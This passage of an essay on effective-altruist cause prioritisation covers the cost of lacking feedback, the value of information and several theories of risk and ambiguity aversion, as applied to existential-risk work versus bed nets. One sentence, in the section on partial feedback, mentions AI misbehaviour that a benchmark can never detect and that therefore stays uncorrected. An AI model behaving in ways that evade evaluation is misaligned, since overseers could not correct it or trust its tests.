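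The psychologist James Shanteau likewise found that experts do well when they judge stable things and get feedback, and badly when they judge changing situations and human behaviour without feedback. In the example of false alarms and nuclear war, this suggests that engineers can estimate well how often sensors fail, but that experts will be bad at predicting what a head of government would do after a false alarm.

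Catastrophe prevention as a whole fails Kahneman and Klein's second condition, but their conditions apply to intuition, so this doesn't discredit every judgement in the field. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will miss Earth doesn't need experience of asteroids that hit, because the theory of gravity has passed many other tests. The conditions are a reason to distrust any number in a calculation that comes only from someone's sense of what is plausible.

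Estimates of how programmes affect the risk of extinction are often very small probabilities, which people judge especially badly. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* says that its writer can hardly tell a 0.0001% chance from a 0.000001% chance, although the first is 100 times as high. It adds that hopes for a glorious future could lead people to choose the larger number without noticing. Someone whose forecasts are tested every week would eventually discover such a bias, but someone who makes only estimates about extinction would not.

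### What testing adds over time

The second loss described in the same essay is the chance to improve interventions by testing them. People who can test interventions can drop those that fail or do harm, spend more on those that work, and refine them. They may also discover something nobody had thought to look for. The essay argues that these gains compound, so testable work should yield much better returns in the long run, other things being equal.

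A made-up model gives an idea of how large the gain might be. Suppose 30% of programmes work, each producing 10 units of good per period, and the rest produce nothing. A donor who never learns which ones work picks a programme and keeps it for ten periods, for an expected total of 0.3 × 10 × 10 = 30 units.

A second donor learns at the end of each period whether the programme worked, keeps it if it did and otherwise tries a new one. This donor has a 30% chance of funding a working programme in the first period, 51% in the second and 97% by the tenth. The expected total is about 77 units, 2.6 times the first donor's.

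The advantage keeps growing after that, but only up to a limit. The second donor eventually gets 10 units in almost every period, while the first expects 3, so the ratio approaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. In general, if a programme works with probability *p*, the limit is 1/*p*. An untestable cause with the same chance of success would still be the better choice if its working programmes did more than 3.3 times as much good. Supporters of work on existential risk usually claim a much larger difference, so the loss from keeping failures doesn't by itself defeat their case.

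Compounding can push the advantage past the limit. If the second donor also learns how to improve a working programme by 10% each period, the expected total over ten periods rises to about 114 units, already 3.8 times the first donor's. But improvement can't continue for ever, because further testing adds little once nets have prevented nearly all the malaria they can.

Harmful programmes hurt the unchecked donor more. Suppose 30% of programmes produce 10 units per period, 50% do nothing and 20% destroy 10 units. The first donor now expects only 10 units over ten periods, because the harmful programmes cancel most of the good. The second donor drops harmful programmes after one period and still expects about 71. In the long run, the ratio of the second donor's total to the first's approaches 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.2), or 10.

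As with the untrained rescuer at the roadside, larger stakes wouldn't help the first donor if harmful programmes were as common as helpful ones. If harmful programmes were more common, larger stakes would increase the expected loss. Whether an unchecked cause is worth funding therefore depends less on how many programmes fail than on whether helpful ones outnumber harmful ones. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* gives a possible example of harm, in which someone uses technology meant to deflect asteroids from Earth to steer one towards an enemy.

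Real feedback is rarely as good as the second donor's or as poor as the first donor's. In the version of the model without harmful programmes, several kinds of partial feedback give these results:

| What the donor learns | Expected units over ten periods |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0 |
| Whether the programme works, but only after five periods | 40.5 |
| Half of all failures, with the other half permanently hidden | 43.7 |
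| Each continuing failure with a 50% chance per period | 62.5 |
| Every failure, at the end of each period | 77.3 |

A check that randomly misses half of the failures still provides more than two thirds of the benefit of perfect feedback, because a failure it misses will probably be caught soon afterwards. If the check always misses the same half, it provides less than a third, because the donor eventually picks a failure that the check can't detect and keeps it. Among the substitutes for outcome feedback in catastrophe prevention, a noisy count of false alarms can therefore still guide improvement well, but a benchmark that can never detect a certain kind of AI misbehaviour leaves that misbehaviour uncorrected, however precisely it measures everything else.

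According to the essay, an ordinary expected value calculation could account for all of this if its starting point were sceptical enough, but probably nobody knows how sceptical to be. The essay recommends rules of thumb such as cluster thinking instead. Similarly, an investor who expects Indian shares to do best this year would probably still do better with a diversified fund, because most people who try to beat the market fail. But investors know this from decades of recorded returns, while people trying to prevent extinction have no such record of how often similar efforts succeed.

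### Paying to learn before choosing

If the lack of feedback causes these losses, a donor can ask how much reducing them would be worth. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a choice, so information has this value only if it could change the choice.

The donor discussed earlier could save 435 lives by spending $1 million on bed nets. Suppose the donor could instead fund a research programme that has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in a million, and a 90% chance of doing nothing. The programme saves 800 lives in expectation, so the donor would choose it. If a perfect study could reveal in advance whether the programme works, the donor would fund it in the 10% of cases where it does and buy nets in the other 90%. This would save about 1,190 lives in expectation, about 390 more than without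 the study.

A less reliable study is worth much less. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the programme works, it is worth about 160 lives. If it is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the donor would fund the programme even after a discouraging result, when it would still save about 550 lives in expectation. To change the decision, the study has to be right at least 66% of the time.

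The value of a study also depends on how much money its result will direct. It would be absurd for a donor with $1 million to give to spend it all on a study. But if later donors would spend $100 million according to the result, and each dollar did as much good as the first, the perfect study would still cost $1 million and would be worth about 39,000 lives. It therefore makes sense for large organisations to investigate and publish their findings, instead of leaving each donor to study the question alone.

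This also helps explain why a 50% chance that a coin lands heads seems different from a 50% chance that a charity fails for some unforeseen reason. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* objects to adjusting a probability for every known doubt and then acting on it as if nothing else mattered. If the donor has adjusted the two probabilities properly, they may have the same consequences for a single choice that nobody can postpone. But a month of investigation might move the charity's chance of failure to 10% or 90%, while further thought won't change the chance for the coin. When the choice comes later, the donor therefore has a reason to investigate the charity first.

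Hurford ended up close to this position. He first planned to give to GiveWell's top charities except when a donation could buy useful information. After long discussions, he decided to put all his donations towards learning what works, and to save the money until good opportunities appeared instead of giving to bed nets in the meantime. He also dropped the idea that a speculative cause must pass a fixed threshold of evidence, because the cost of more evidence matters. Researchers had already run 22 trials of bed nets, and a 23rd would be worthwhile only if it answered a narrower question. Hurford went on to run an institute that works on AI policy.

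The reply to the feedback objection is that research into how to judge untestable interventions may itself be the best use of money, as Gram_Stone suggested in 2016. If very large sums will be spent on reducing existential risk over the coming decades, a method that directs them even slightly better could be worth far more than it costs. The research would be useful even if it showed that most such programmes achieve nothing, because their money could then go to bed nets.

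This research can suffer from the same lack of feedback. Someone who proposes a way to judge programmes for preventing extinction can't test it against actual extinctions. Hurford thought good opportunities to buy information were hard to find. His example was metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, which had worked on some problems for centuries without clear progress. A donor who funds decades of inconclusive analysis gets no information in the relevant sense, because the analysis doesn't change any choice.

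Some of the research has checkable results. Researchers can test a forecasting method on questions that resolve soon, and they can re-examine old cost-effectiveness estimates to see how far they usually fall. They can even measure part of the error in estimates that nobody will check against outcomes. Suppose two teams independently estimate the effects of many programmes, and their estimates of the same programme differ with a standard deviation of 0.71 orders of magnitude. If both teams are equally reliable, each team's errors have a standard deviation of about half an order. If each team's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.12 orders across all the programmes, the programmes' true effects have a standard deviation of about one order. These figures gave the 80% weight in the earlier example, and researchers can calculate them without observing any outcomes.

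Like reciprocal scoring, this method can't detect an error that both teams share. The researchers would mistake the shared error for a real difference between programmes and give the estimates too much weight. Recruiting teams with different training and assumptions would reduce shared error, but nobody could measure how much remained.

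## What different kinds of risk aversion recommend

Two donors can agree on every estimate and still choose different charities because they have different attitudes to risk. Some people accept that work on existential risk has a higher expected value than bed nets, but give to bed nets because the alternative seems like too much of a gamble. Whether risk aversion supports that choice depends on which kind of risk they want to avoid.

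Risk aversion over outcomes gives extra weight to the worse ways the whole world could turn out. A donor with this attitude dreads a pandemic that ends civilisation, whatever part the donor played in it. Risk aversion over difference-making gives extra weight to the possibility that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm, so a donor might dread giving away $1 million for nothing even if the pandemic never comes.

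The third attitude is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Gram_Stone suspected that it was behind some of the reluctance to fund work on existential risk. The usual illustration has two urns, one with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. If drawing a black ball wins $100, many people prefer to draw from the first urn. They also prefer it when red wins, even though red and black can't both make up less than half of the balls in the second urn.

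These attitudes all differ from diminishing returns. A second million dollars improves most people's lives less than the first did, so they have a reason to refuse a double-or-nothing bet even if they don't mind risk as such. A charity can run out of districts that need nets, which is a reason to give the next dollar elsewhere even if nothing is uncertain. But the five-thousandth person saved from a disaster matters as much as the first, so a donor who counts lives equally and still avoids gambles with them must have a reason other than diminishing returns.

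### Weighting the worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed the leading theory of such choices, risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two possible outcomes, it gives

value = worse value + r(*p*) × (better value − worse value),

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome. The risk function r turns that chance into a weight. If r(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 25%, so the worse outcome counts for more. With three or more outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst and adds each step up, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well.

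*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is certain to see 49 species at one nature reserve. At another, she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50, but with r(*p*) = *p*² it is worth only 25 to her, so she chooses the first. Diminishing returns can't explain this choice, because her pleasure per species stays constant.

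The economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that diminishing returns can't explain either. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose getting nothing has a value of 0 and getting $1 million has a value of 1. For someone who maximises expected utility, the first preference requires $5 million to be worth less than 1.1, and the second requires it to be worth more than 1.1. With r(*p*) = *p*², both preferences make sense if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99.

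Not everyone accepts that this calls for a new theory. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, mentions an older suggestion that the outcomes are incompletely described. Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing suffers regret, and if that regret counts as part of the outcome, expected utility theory may fit the choices.

### Two gifts

The formula's recommendation can depend heavily on what a donor applies it to. In a constructed example, a donor with the risk function r(*p*) = *p*² chooses between two gifts. The first will certainly save one life. The second lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 5,000 people from 10% to 9.9%, which saves five lives in expectation.

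Suppose the donor is averse to risk over outcomes. If we count the disaster as −5,000 and its absence as 0, the world without either gift has a value of −5,000 + 0.9² × 5,000, or −950. The preventive gift raises the chance of avoiding the disaster to 90.1%, which raises the value to about −941. The gift is therefore worth about 9 lives, and the donor should choose it.

Now suppose the donor is averse to risk over difference-making. The preventive gift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the 5,000 people, and otherwise it changes nothing. Its value is 0.001² × 5,000, or 0.005 lives, so the donor should choose the gift that is certain to save one person.

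| Gift | Expected value | Risk-averse over outcomes | Risk-averse over difference-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly saves one life | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lowers the risk of the disaster | 5 | 9 | 0.005 |

Two donors with the same risk function and the same facts reach opposite conclusions about prevention if one applies the function to how the world turns out and the other to what the gift achieves. The first donor sees the disaster as the bad outcome, so prevention is a kind of insurance. The second wants to avoid wasting the gift, and a gift to prevention will almost certainly be wasted.

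Risk aversion over outcomes doesn't always favour prevention. If the disaster had a 95% chance of happening and the gift lowered this to 94.9%, the gift would still save five lives in expectation, but the first donor would value it at only about 0.5. With r(*p*) = *p*², a small reduction in risk is worth more than its expected value if the disaster's probability is below 50%, and less if it is above 50%. A donor who gives extra weight to the worst case places little value on a slightly better chance of escaping a disaster that will probably happen anyway. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, likewise say that this attitude might well strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes but could also weaken it.

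### When survival could be the worst outcome

In the example of the two gifts, the disaster is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew argues that human extinction may not be the worst outcome, because humanity could instead survive for a very long time in misery. His simplified model has four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life and counts misery as negative.

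| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(*p*) = *p*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. The happy future matters 100 times as much as the miserable one in expected value, so the donation adds about a billion years of happy life in expectation. By comparison, saving 100 young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years.

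The weights in the last column reverse the comparison. They make the happy future count much less than its probability and the miserable future somewhat more, so misery matters nearly five times as much as happiness. Because anything that makes survival more likely also makes the miserable future more likely, the model ranks donating to prevent extinction below doing nothing, and ranks both below donating to a hypothetical charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

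This result doesn't require extreme risk aversion. With this risk function, Sheila would value an even chance of seeing 100 birds about as much as seeing 35 for certain. On Pettigrew's numbers, the ranking switches when the exponent reaches about 1.4.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction and for a wide range of changes to that probability. It is less secure if the happy future is much better than the miserable one is bad, for example because art and science have value of their own. At an exponent of 1.5, making the happy future somewhat more than 2.5 times as valuable is enough to restore the case for preventing extinction. Lowering the chance of the miserable future from one in 10 million to less than about one in 24 million has the same effect. We have no evidence that can distinguish between those two probabilities, yet they lead to opposite recommendations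 in the model.

Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to hasten extinction. Many readers will take his conclusion as proof that something is wrong with measuring an outcome's goodness by its total happiness minus its total suffering, or with judging acts only by their consequences. He leaves open which lesson to draw. The model shows that donors who are averse to risk over outcomes can't assume that this attitude supports work against extinction. They also need either to believe that survival is very unlikely to be worse than extinction or to work on making the future better as well as longer.

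### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the argument applies only to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone else with the example of eight climbers roped together. The leader has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch and has no time to ask the others. All eight agree about the value of the summit, the harm of a fall and the chances of each, but three are too risk-averse to want to go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, even though most of the group would continue.

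Buchak had already proposed a principle for such cases. Someone who chooses for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. Her example is an acquaintance with a painful injury that may be a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice would leave some pain in either case. She thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She puts the limit of reasonable risk aversion at giving the worse half of the outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. With r(*p*) = *p*², the worse half gets three times as much weight.

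Pettigrew thinks this principle is too strict because it would let one extremely cautious person veto a nuclear power station. He would combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious. Because most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, he argues that even a donor who doesn't mind risk should choose as a risk-averse person would. If he is right, the argument for hastening extinction applies to that donor as well.

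Andreas Mogensen replies with a simple case in a working paper. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both have the risk function r(*p*) = *p*². They can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or a coin flip can give one of them 11 and the other 0. Pettigrew's method adds up welfare before considering risk. The flip gives a total of 11 however the coin lands, which is better than 10, so his method favours the flip. But each of them values the flip at only 0.25 × 11, or 2.75, and would much rather have the certain 5. Mogensen argues that a principle based on respect for people's attitudes to risk can't justify imposing a gamble on them that they would both refuse.

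Pettigrew answers that people are entitled to a say in which risk function the decision-maker uses, but not in the final choice. He argues that facts and morality settle the probabilities and the values, leaving only the attitude to risk open. In the published version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) rejects this with a case in which two people both prefer one gamble to another, but total welfare is the same under either, whatever happens. A decision-maker who picks the gamble they both like less can't defend the choice by appealing to the pair's shared attitude to risk, since every other attitude would have permitted it too.

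The alternative is to work out how good each option is for each person, given that person's attitude to risk, and then add up the results. Mogensen thinks respect requires this, but the method doesn't work for the far future because different choices bring different people into existence. A person who might never be born has no welfare level in outcomes where they don't exist, so the formula can't give a value for them. Some philosophers set that welfare at zero, which Mogensen finds as incredible as the idea that logic has a temperature.

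He also considers a fix that first evaluates each possible population as if it were certain to exist, then applies the formula again across populations. In an example from the working paper that uses this fix, merely adding one person with a life worth living to one of the three possible outcomes lowers an option's score from 6.67 to 4.55.

Mogensen's reply refutes the argument that every donor must act on future people's risk aversion, or at least shows that nobody yet has a workable principle for requiring it. It doesn't affect Pettigrew's argument about donors who are risk-averse themselves. To reject his conclusion, they would still have to dispute his numbers, his measure of value or Buchak's formula.

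### Why difference-making can conflict with benevolence

The donor who prefers to save one life for certain cares instead about the effect of their own gift. Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude, though common among people who want to do good, isn't purely benevolent. They define a purely benevolent person as someone who prefers one option to another exactly when the first is better.

The simplest cases of wanting to be the one who helps involve no uncertainty. Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a drowning child before Abdullah can, although he would be the better rescuer, so the child could die because of her preference. Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die, and if it is mild, he will save two and one will die. He hopes it is severe, but this does no harm because he can't choose how severe it is. With uncertainty, however, the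 same focus on oneself can lead people to choose a worse option.

In one of their cases, a fair coin determines how good the world will be. They leave the size of one bonus open, and with a bonus of 10 the values are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The donor does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| The donor chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| The donor chooses B | 10 | 30 |

Option A makes a difference of 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B makes a difference of 0 or 30. A donor who applies r(*p*) = *p*² to the difference values B at 0.25 × 30, or 7.5, and therefore chooses A. But the world's total value is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and equally likely to be 10 or 30 under B. Someone who cares only about how good the world is could not prefer A, however cautious they are. The same risk function applied to the world's total value gives 12.5 for A and 15 for B.

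B stochastically dominates A, which means that B is at least as likely as A to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some. The donor rejects B because it might leave the world as it would have been without them, and so gives up the world's chance of a better result to guarantee a personal contribution.

Groups of risk-averse people can do even worse. In another case from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does some harm, which we can set at half a life. The risky project saves four lives or none, with equal probability, and exactly one of the two men's risky projects would succeed. With r(*p*) = *p*², each man values the risky project at 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the safe one at 1.5. Both therefore choose the safe project, and together they save the equivalent of three lives. If both had chosen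 the risky one, they would have saved four for certain.

Benevolent people can also end up with a bad joint result because they have wrong beliefs about what the others will do or disagree about the probabilities. But Rio and Renzo agree about everything, and each can predict the other's choice, so Greaves and colleagues conclude that only the pair's preferences explain their bad result. The researchers prove that people who share the same probabilities and maximise the expected value of the same measure of goodness always have at least one stable set of choices that no other set is certain to beat.

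Greaves and colleagues admit that this argument from groups isn't decisive. Two people who care only about the world can also end up with a result that is certainly worse if one of them is more risk-averse than the other. Greaves and colleagues could reply that benevolence requires a particular degree of risk aversion, or that the two have merely failed to coordinate. The coin case is stronger because it involves only one person's attitude to risk.

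Rio and Renzo could solve their problem by caring about the difference they make together, but it is hard to say why the group should include only them. Suppose 100 donors each give to prevent the disaster in the earlier example, and together their gifts remove the whole 10% risk. If each donor considers only their own gift, each gift is worth 0.005 lives and all 100 are worth 0.5. If the donors count their gifts as one, that gift has a 10% chance of saving 5,000 people and is worth 50. The money and its effects are the same, but the value is a hundred times higher because the donors consider the difference they make as a group. Widening the group to include everyone brings this approach closer to caring about the world as a whole.

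### The case for wanting one's own gift to count

The best defence of these preferences is that they aren't only about benevolence. A donor may also reasonably want her life's work to have mattered. A woman who gives a third of her income to bed nets for 40 years can be fairly confident that there are children alive because of her. If she gives the money to extinction prevention instead, she will almost certainly have changed nothing. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues on similar grounds that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value when the chance of success is tiny.

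Greaves and colleagues accept that a desire for a meaningful life can explain such preferences, and that it isn't always wrong to act on something other than benevolence. But they object that many of these donors seek meaning through benevolence. Once such donors realise that a preference works against what is best for the world, they can't coherently think that acting on it makes their lives more meaningful. Greaves and colleagues think genuine benevolence would be a more meaningful project than "some semi-egoistic halfway house".

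That answer works well against a donor who claims only to want the world to be better, but less well against one who openly has two aims. Most people think the woman could have kept the money, and if she was free to spend it on herself, it is hard to see why she should not be free to give some of it in a way that makes the sacrifice meaningful to her. But this defence concerns the meaning of her own life, so it gives a government or a foundation that spends other people's money no reason to share her preference. Greaves and colleagues also mention that some donors may favour global health because compassion or justice demands it more strongly, which has nothing to do with risk.

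### Ambiguity about the gift and about the world

Ambiguity aversion divides in the same way. One common model assumes that a person has a range of probabilities in mind instead of a single one, and evaluates an option by

value = (1 − α) × highest expected value + α × lowest expected value.

The number α measures how pessimistic the person is. At 0.5 they give both ends of the range equal weight, and at 1 they consider only the worst estimate.

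In a constructed example, a donor with an α of 0.8 can either save 435 lives with bed nets or fund research against a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. The donor thinks the research lowers the risk by between zero and two in ten million, so it would save between 0 and 1,600 lives in expectation. If the donor is averse to ambiguity in the difference they make, they value the research at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1,600 = 320 lives and choose the nets.

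A donor who is averse to ambiguity about the world has to consider how dangerous the world is without the research. Suppose that on an optimistic theory, the risk of the catastrophe is 1% and the research does nothing, while on a pessimistic theory, the risk is 20% and the research lowers it by two in ten million. This donor gives the pessimistic theory a weight of 0.8 because the world is worse off if it is true. The research is now worth 0.8 × 1,600, or 1,280 lives, which is more than the nets. If the research worked only on the optimistic theory, its value would fall back to 320 lives.

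Greaves and colleagues argue that the total risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to expect attempts to reduce it to make the value of the world more ambiguous rather than less. They also note that cost-effectiveness estimates for asteroid defence are much better constrained than those for preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and that even bed nets have very ambiguous effects on the far future. Buchak's working paper *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* (2022) covers the same choices, and Greaves and colleagues cite it for what follows when donors apply their attitudes to risk and ambiguity to the value of the world rather than to the difference they make.

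Their case against difference-making is weaker here. On a reasonable definition, a donor who is averse only to ambiguity in their own effect can still always prefer a stochastically dominant option, so the argument from the coin case doesn't carry over. The argument from groups still applies. Suppose Bussaba wins if the ball is black and Rochana wins if it is red, and each may bet on either an urn with a known mixture or one with an unknown mixture. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves the equivalent of 10.5. If they think the unknown urn could contain anything from 40% to 60% black balls, both will choose the known urn when α is above about 0.62. Together they will then save 10 lives for certain, although they would have been certain to save the equivalent of 10.5 if both had chosen the unknown urn.

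### How each attitude ranks real causes

Laura Duffy wrote *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* for Rethink Priorities, an institute that studies how to do the most good. The report applies several of these attitudes to estimates for actual and hypothetical charities, and includes two imagined projects against existential risk. The riskier project has larger expected effects but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to make things worse. Duffy evaluated each project twice, first assuming its effects would last 100 to 1,000 years and then assuming they would last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

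The scores below show the order of magnitude of the value of a $1,000 donation. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, and −3 means the donation is worse than doing nothing by at least 1,000 units. Units can differ between columns, so the scores are most useful for comparing charities within a column.

| Charity or project | Expected value | Risk-averse over outcomes | Risk- and ambiguity-averse over outcomes | Risk-averse over difference-making | Ambiguity-averse about the reduction in risk |
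|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier project, long-lasting effects | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 | −5 |
| Safer project, long-lasting effects | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Riskier project, shorter effects | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Safer project, shorter effects | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A donor who is averse only to risk over outcomes still ranks the riskier project with long-lasting effects first. A donor who is averse to risk over difference-making ranks all four projects to reduce existential risk below doing nothing. Ambiguity aversion makes the riskier project a bad choice but hardly changes the score of the safer one, which is likely to help and unlikely to backfire.

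The scores are negative because they account for possible harm. The preventive gift in the earlier example couldn't do harm, so it kept a small positive value. Suppose a gift has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 people and a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 5,000. It saves 2.5 lives in expectation, but with r(*p*) = *p*² applied to the difference made, it is worth about −5. The formula nearly doubles the weight of the harm and gives almost no weight to the benefit.

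Mild risk aversion is enough to produce this result. A donor who maximises expected value would give up saving 10 people for certain in exchange for any chance above 1% of saving 1,000. Rethink Priorities reports that a donor who insists on at least 3%, and is averse to making no difference, should reject every project against existential risk in the model. A donor with r(*p*) = *p*² would insist on 10%.

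Attitudes to risk also change the ranking within a cause. Campaigning for road safety laws in poor countries has about a 24% chance of success in the model and roughly the same expected value as bed nets. Even low to moderate aversion to making no difference at least halves the campaign's value relative to nets.

The scores depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. Duffy describes many of the inputs as guesses or considered judgements. The riskier project's expected value falls by two orders of magnitude if its effects last for centuries instead of tens of thousands of years. The score for hens is based on a probability of about 90% that they are sentient and, if they are, an average capacity for welfare that is 29% of a human's. The model covers only the direct effects of small donations made at one time, and leaves out diminishing returns to spending.

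The model also leaves out a long future full of human misery, the possibility that drives Pettigrew's argument. Its worst states of the world combine the suffering of hens and shrimp with the loss of humanity's future. Rethink Priorities lists future suffering as a possible extension. Until someone adds it, the high scores for existential risk work under risk aversion over outcomes apply only to donors who think losing the future is worse than anything it might contain.

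## Whether the objection is risk aversion

A donor may ask a charity for visible results to choose better next time, or just to be assured that their money achieved something. If this wish for assurance explains the whole feedback objection, the objection is a form of risk aversion over difference-making, and it gives no reason to doubt estimates of what prevention achieves.

*Existential risk as common cause*, by the pseudonymous writer technicalities (2018), argued that people with almost any values should want to prevent extinction, since art, friendship and knowledge all need someone alive to enjoy them. In the comments, technicalities quoted Kaufman's doubts about progress without feedback and suggested that his view might be "equivalent to risk aversion (the bad kind) somehow", but wasn't sure. The writer took the doubts seriously enough to concentrate on the part of AI safety that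 uses machine learning.

### The case for the reduction

The suggestion came without an argument, but an example from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum is a good basis for one. Alex, an imaginary donor, expects to give away $1 million over a lifetime. A poverty charity would save 250 lives with it, at $4,000 each. Alex estimates that an organisation working on existential risk would save 2,500 lives in expectation, but chooses the poverty charity because the other gift would almost certainly change nothing. The writer who invented Alex suspected that this choice was a kind of moral narcissism, and admitted having made it too.

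If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, saving 2,500 lives in expectation means having about a one in 3.2 million chance of preventing it. A donor who squares the probability of making a difference, as in the earlier examples, would value that chance at 0.0008 lives. A donor who is risk averse over difference-making would therefore choose as Alex does.

Suppose an infallible oracle offered to tell Alex, a century from now, whether the gift had prevented a catastrophe. Alex would then get the feedback that existential risk work lacks, though far too late to use it. The oracle would almost certainly report that the gift had changed nothing. If Alex still refused to give, the reason would have to be the likely answer rather than the lack of one. This is the best argument for reducing the objection to risk aversion. A donor who has accepted the estimate and will never give again can't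 use the results to correct anything, so a demand to see them must have some other purpose.

If critics of existential risk work are all like Alex, they have to answer Greaves, MacAskill and their co-authors, who argue that Alex's attitude can lead donors to choose what is worse for the world. Snowden (2019) goes further in *Should we give to more than one charity?* He thinks people may be cautious in choices that affect only themselves, but should reject risk aversion when choosing between gambles with other people's welfare.

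### What donors seem to mean

Others in the discussion doubted that Alex was typical. One commenter, who had written a paper on risk aversion and charity, thought that most people who cite risk aversion as a reason to support global poverty work don't use the term as decision theorists do. They mean that evidence deserves a lot of weight because people are bad at abstract reasoning, so they think existential risk work is much less likely to succeed than its supporters do. The commenter said this view might be mistaken but didn't consider it selfish.

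Another commenter suspected that Alex didn't believe the tenfold estimate and later described that disbelief as risk aversion. The difference matters because disbelief alone could justify Alex's choice. If Alex thinks the model behind the estimate has a 10% chance of being sound, and that the gift otherwise does nothing, the expected number of lives saved falls from 2,500 to 250, the same as for the poverty charity. Below 10%, Alex should choose the poverty charity even with no aversion to risk.

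Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that many philanthropists don't believe existential risk work has higher expected value than global health work. They limit their argument to people who accept that claim but still feel drawn to global health. Their example is Evie, who has $1,000 to give and accepts the claim, even though her gift may have only one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. The example shows how attitude to risk can affect a donor who has no doubts about the estimate, but not how many real donors have no doubts.

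Some people clearly have the other worry, which is about methods. A researcher in the same discussion had left work on tropical diseases for existential risk and still felt uneasy six years later. The researcher could accept having backed a sensible bet that turned out not to matter, or someone else playing the decisive part, but worried more that the field might not be doing the right work. A guarantee of personal credit wouldn't address that worry.

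The reduction doesn't fit Kaufman well either. He tried to devote half of his effort to recruiting for effective altruism, which someone who mainly wanted proof of a personal contribution would have avoided.

People also object to how others give, and a wish for assurance about one's own gift doesn't explain that. Hayley Clatterbuck, writing for WIT, a research team at Rethink Priorities, imagines Jane, a philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from fighting child malnutrition to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, but there are so many of them that the expected benefit is larger than that of fighting malnutrition. An onlooker might protest that Jane is almost certainly wasting the money. The onlooker may well be averse to the risk that a gift makes no difference, but has no gift of their own at stake. So some critics'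 objection can come down to risk aversion without being selfish.

Four hypothetical cases can separate these motives. Each removes some of the features that usually occur together in existential risk work, such as poor estimates, low odds and hidden results.

### Known odds and a result nobody will see

A ship carrying 5,000 people is leaving on a voyage from which no message can return. On the way, a machine will draw one ball from a drum of 1,000, and the ship will be lost if the ball is one of the 100 red ones. A donor can pay to replace one red ball with a white one, which lowers the risk from 10% to 9.9% and saves five lives in expectation. For the same money, the donor could instead send medicine on another ship, which is certain to arrive safely but also can't send messages. The medicine will save exactly one passenger.

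The donor will never see the result of either gift, so the claim about outcomes holds for both. The claim about methods doesn't apply, because anyone can count the balls. Reports from the ship wouldn't improve later choices, because the donor would have the same reason to replace a red ball on the next ship whichever ball the machine drew.

The odds and stakes are the same as in the earlier example of the two gifts, so a risk-neutral donor replaces the ball. A donor who is averse to risk over difference-making values the replacement at only 0.005 lives and sends the medicine instead. Anyone who sends the medicine because replacing the ball will probably change nothing has this aversion, and their objection to existential risk work does reduce to it. But a critic of existential risk work who would still replace the ball must have a different objection.

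A defender of the reduction could reply that most critics would send the medicine. That may be true, and a survey could test it. The answer would also depend on what people count as making a difference. WIT asks whether making a difference requires actually causing a good outcome or only raising its objective chance. If lowering the chance of disaster is enough, the new ball is certain to make a difference, and even a very cautious donor can choose it. If only actual causes count, the ball has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a difference.

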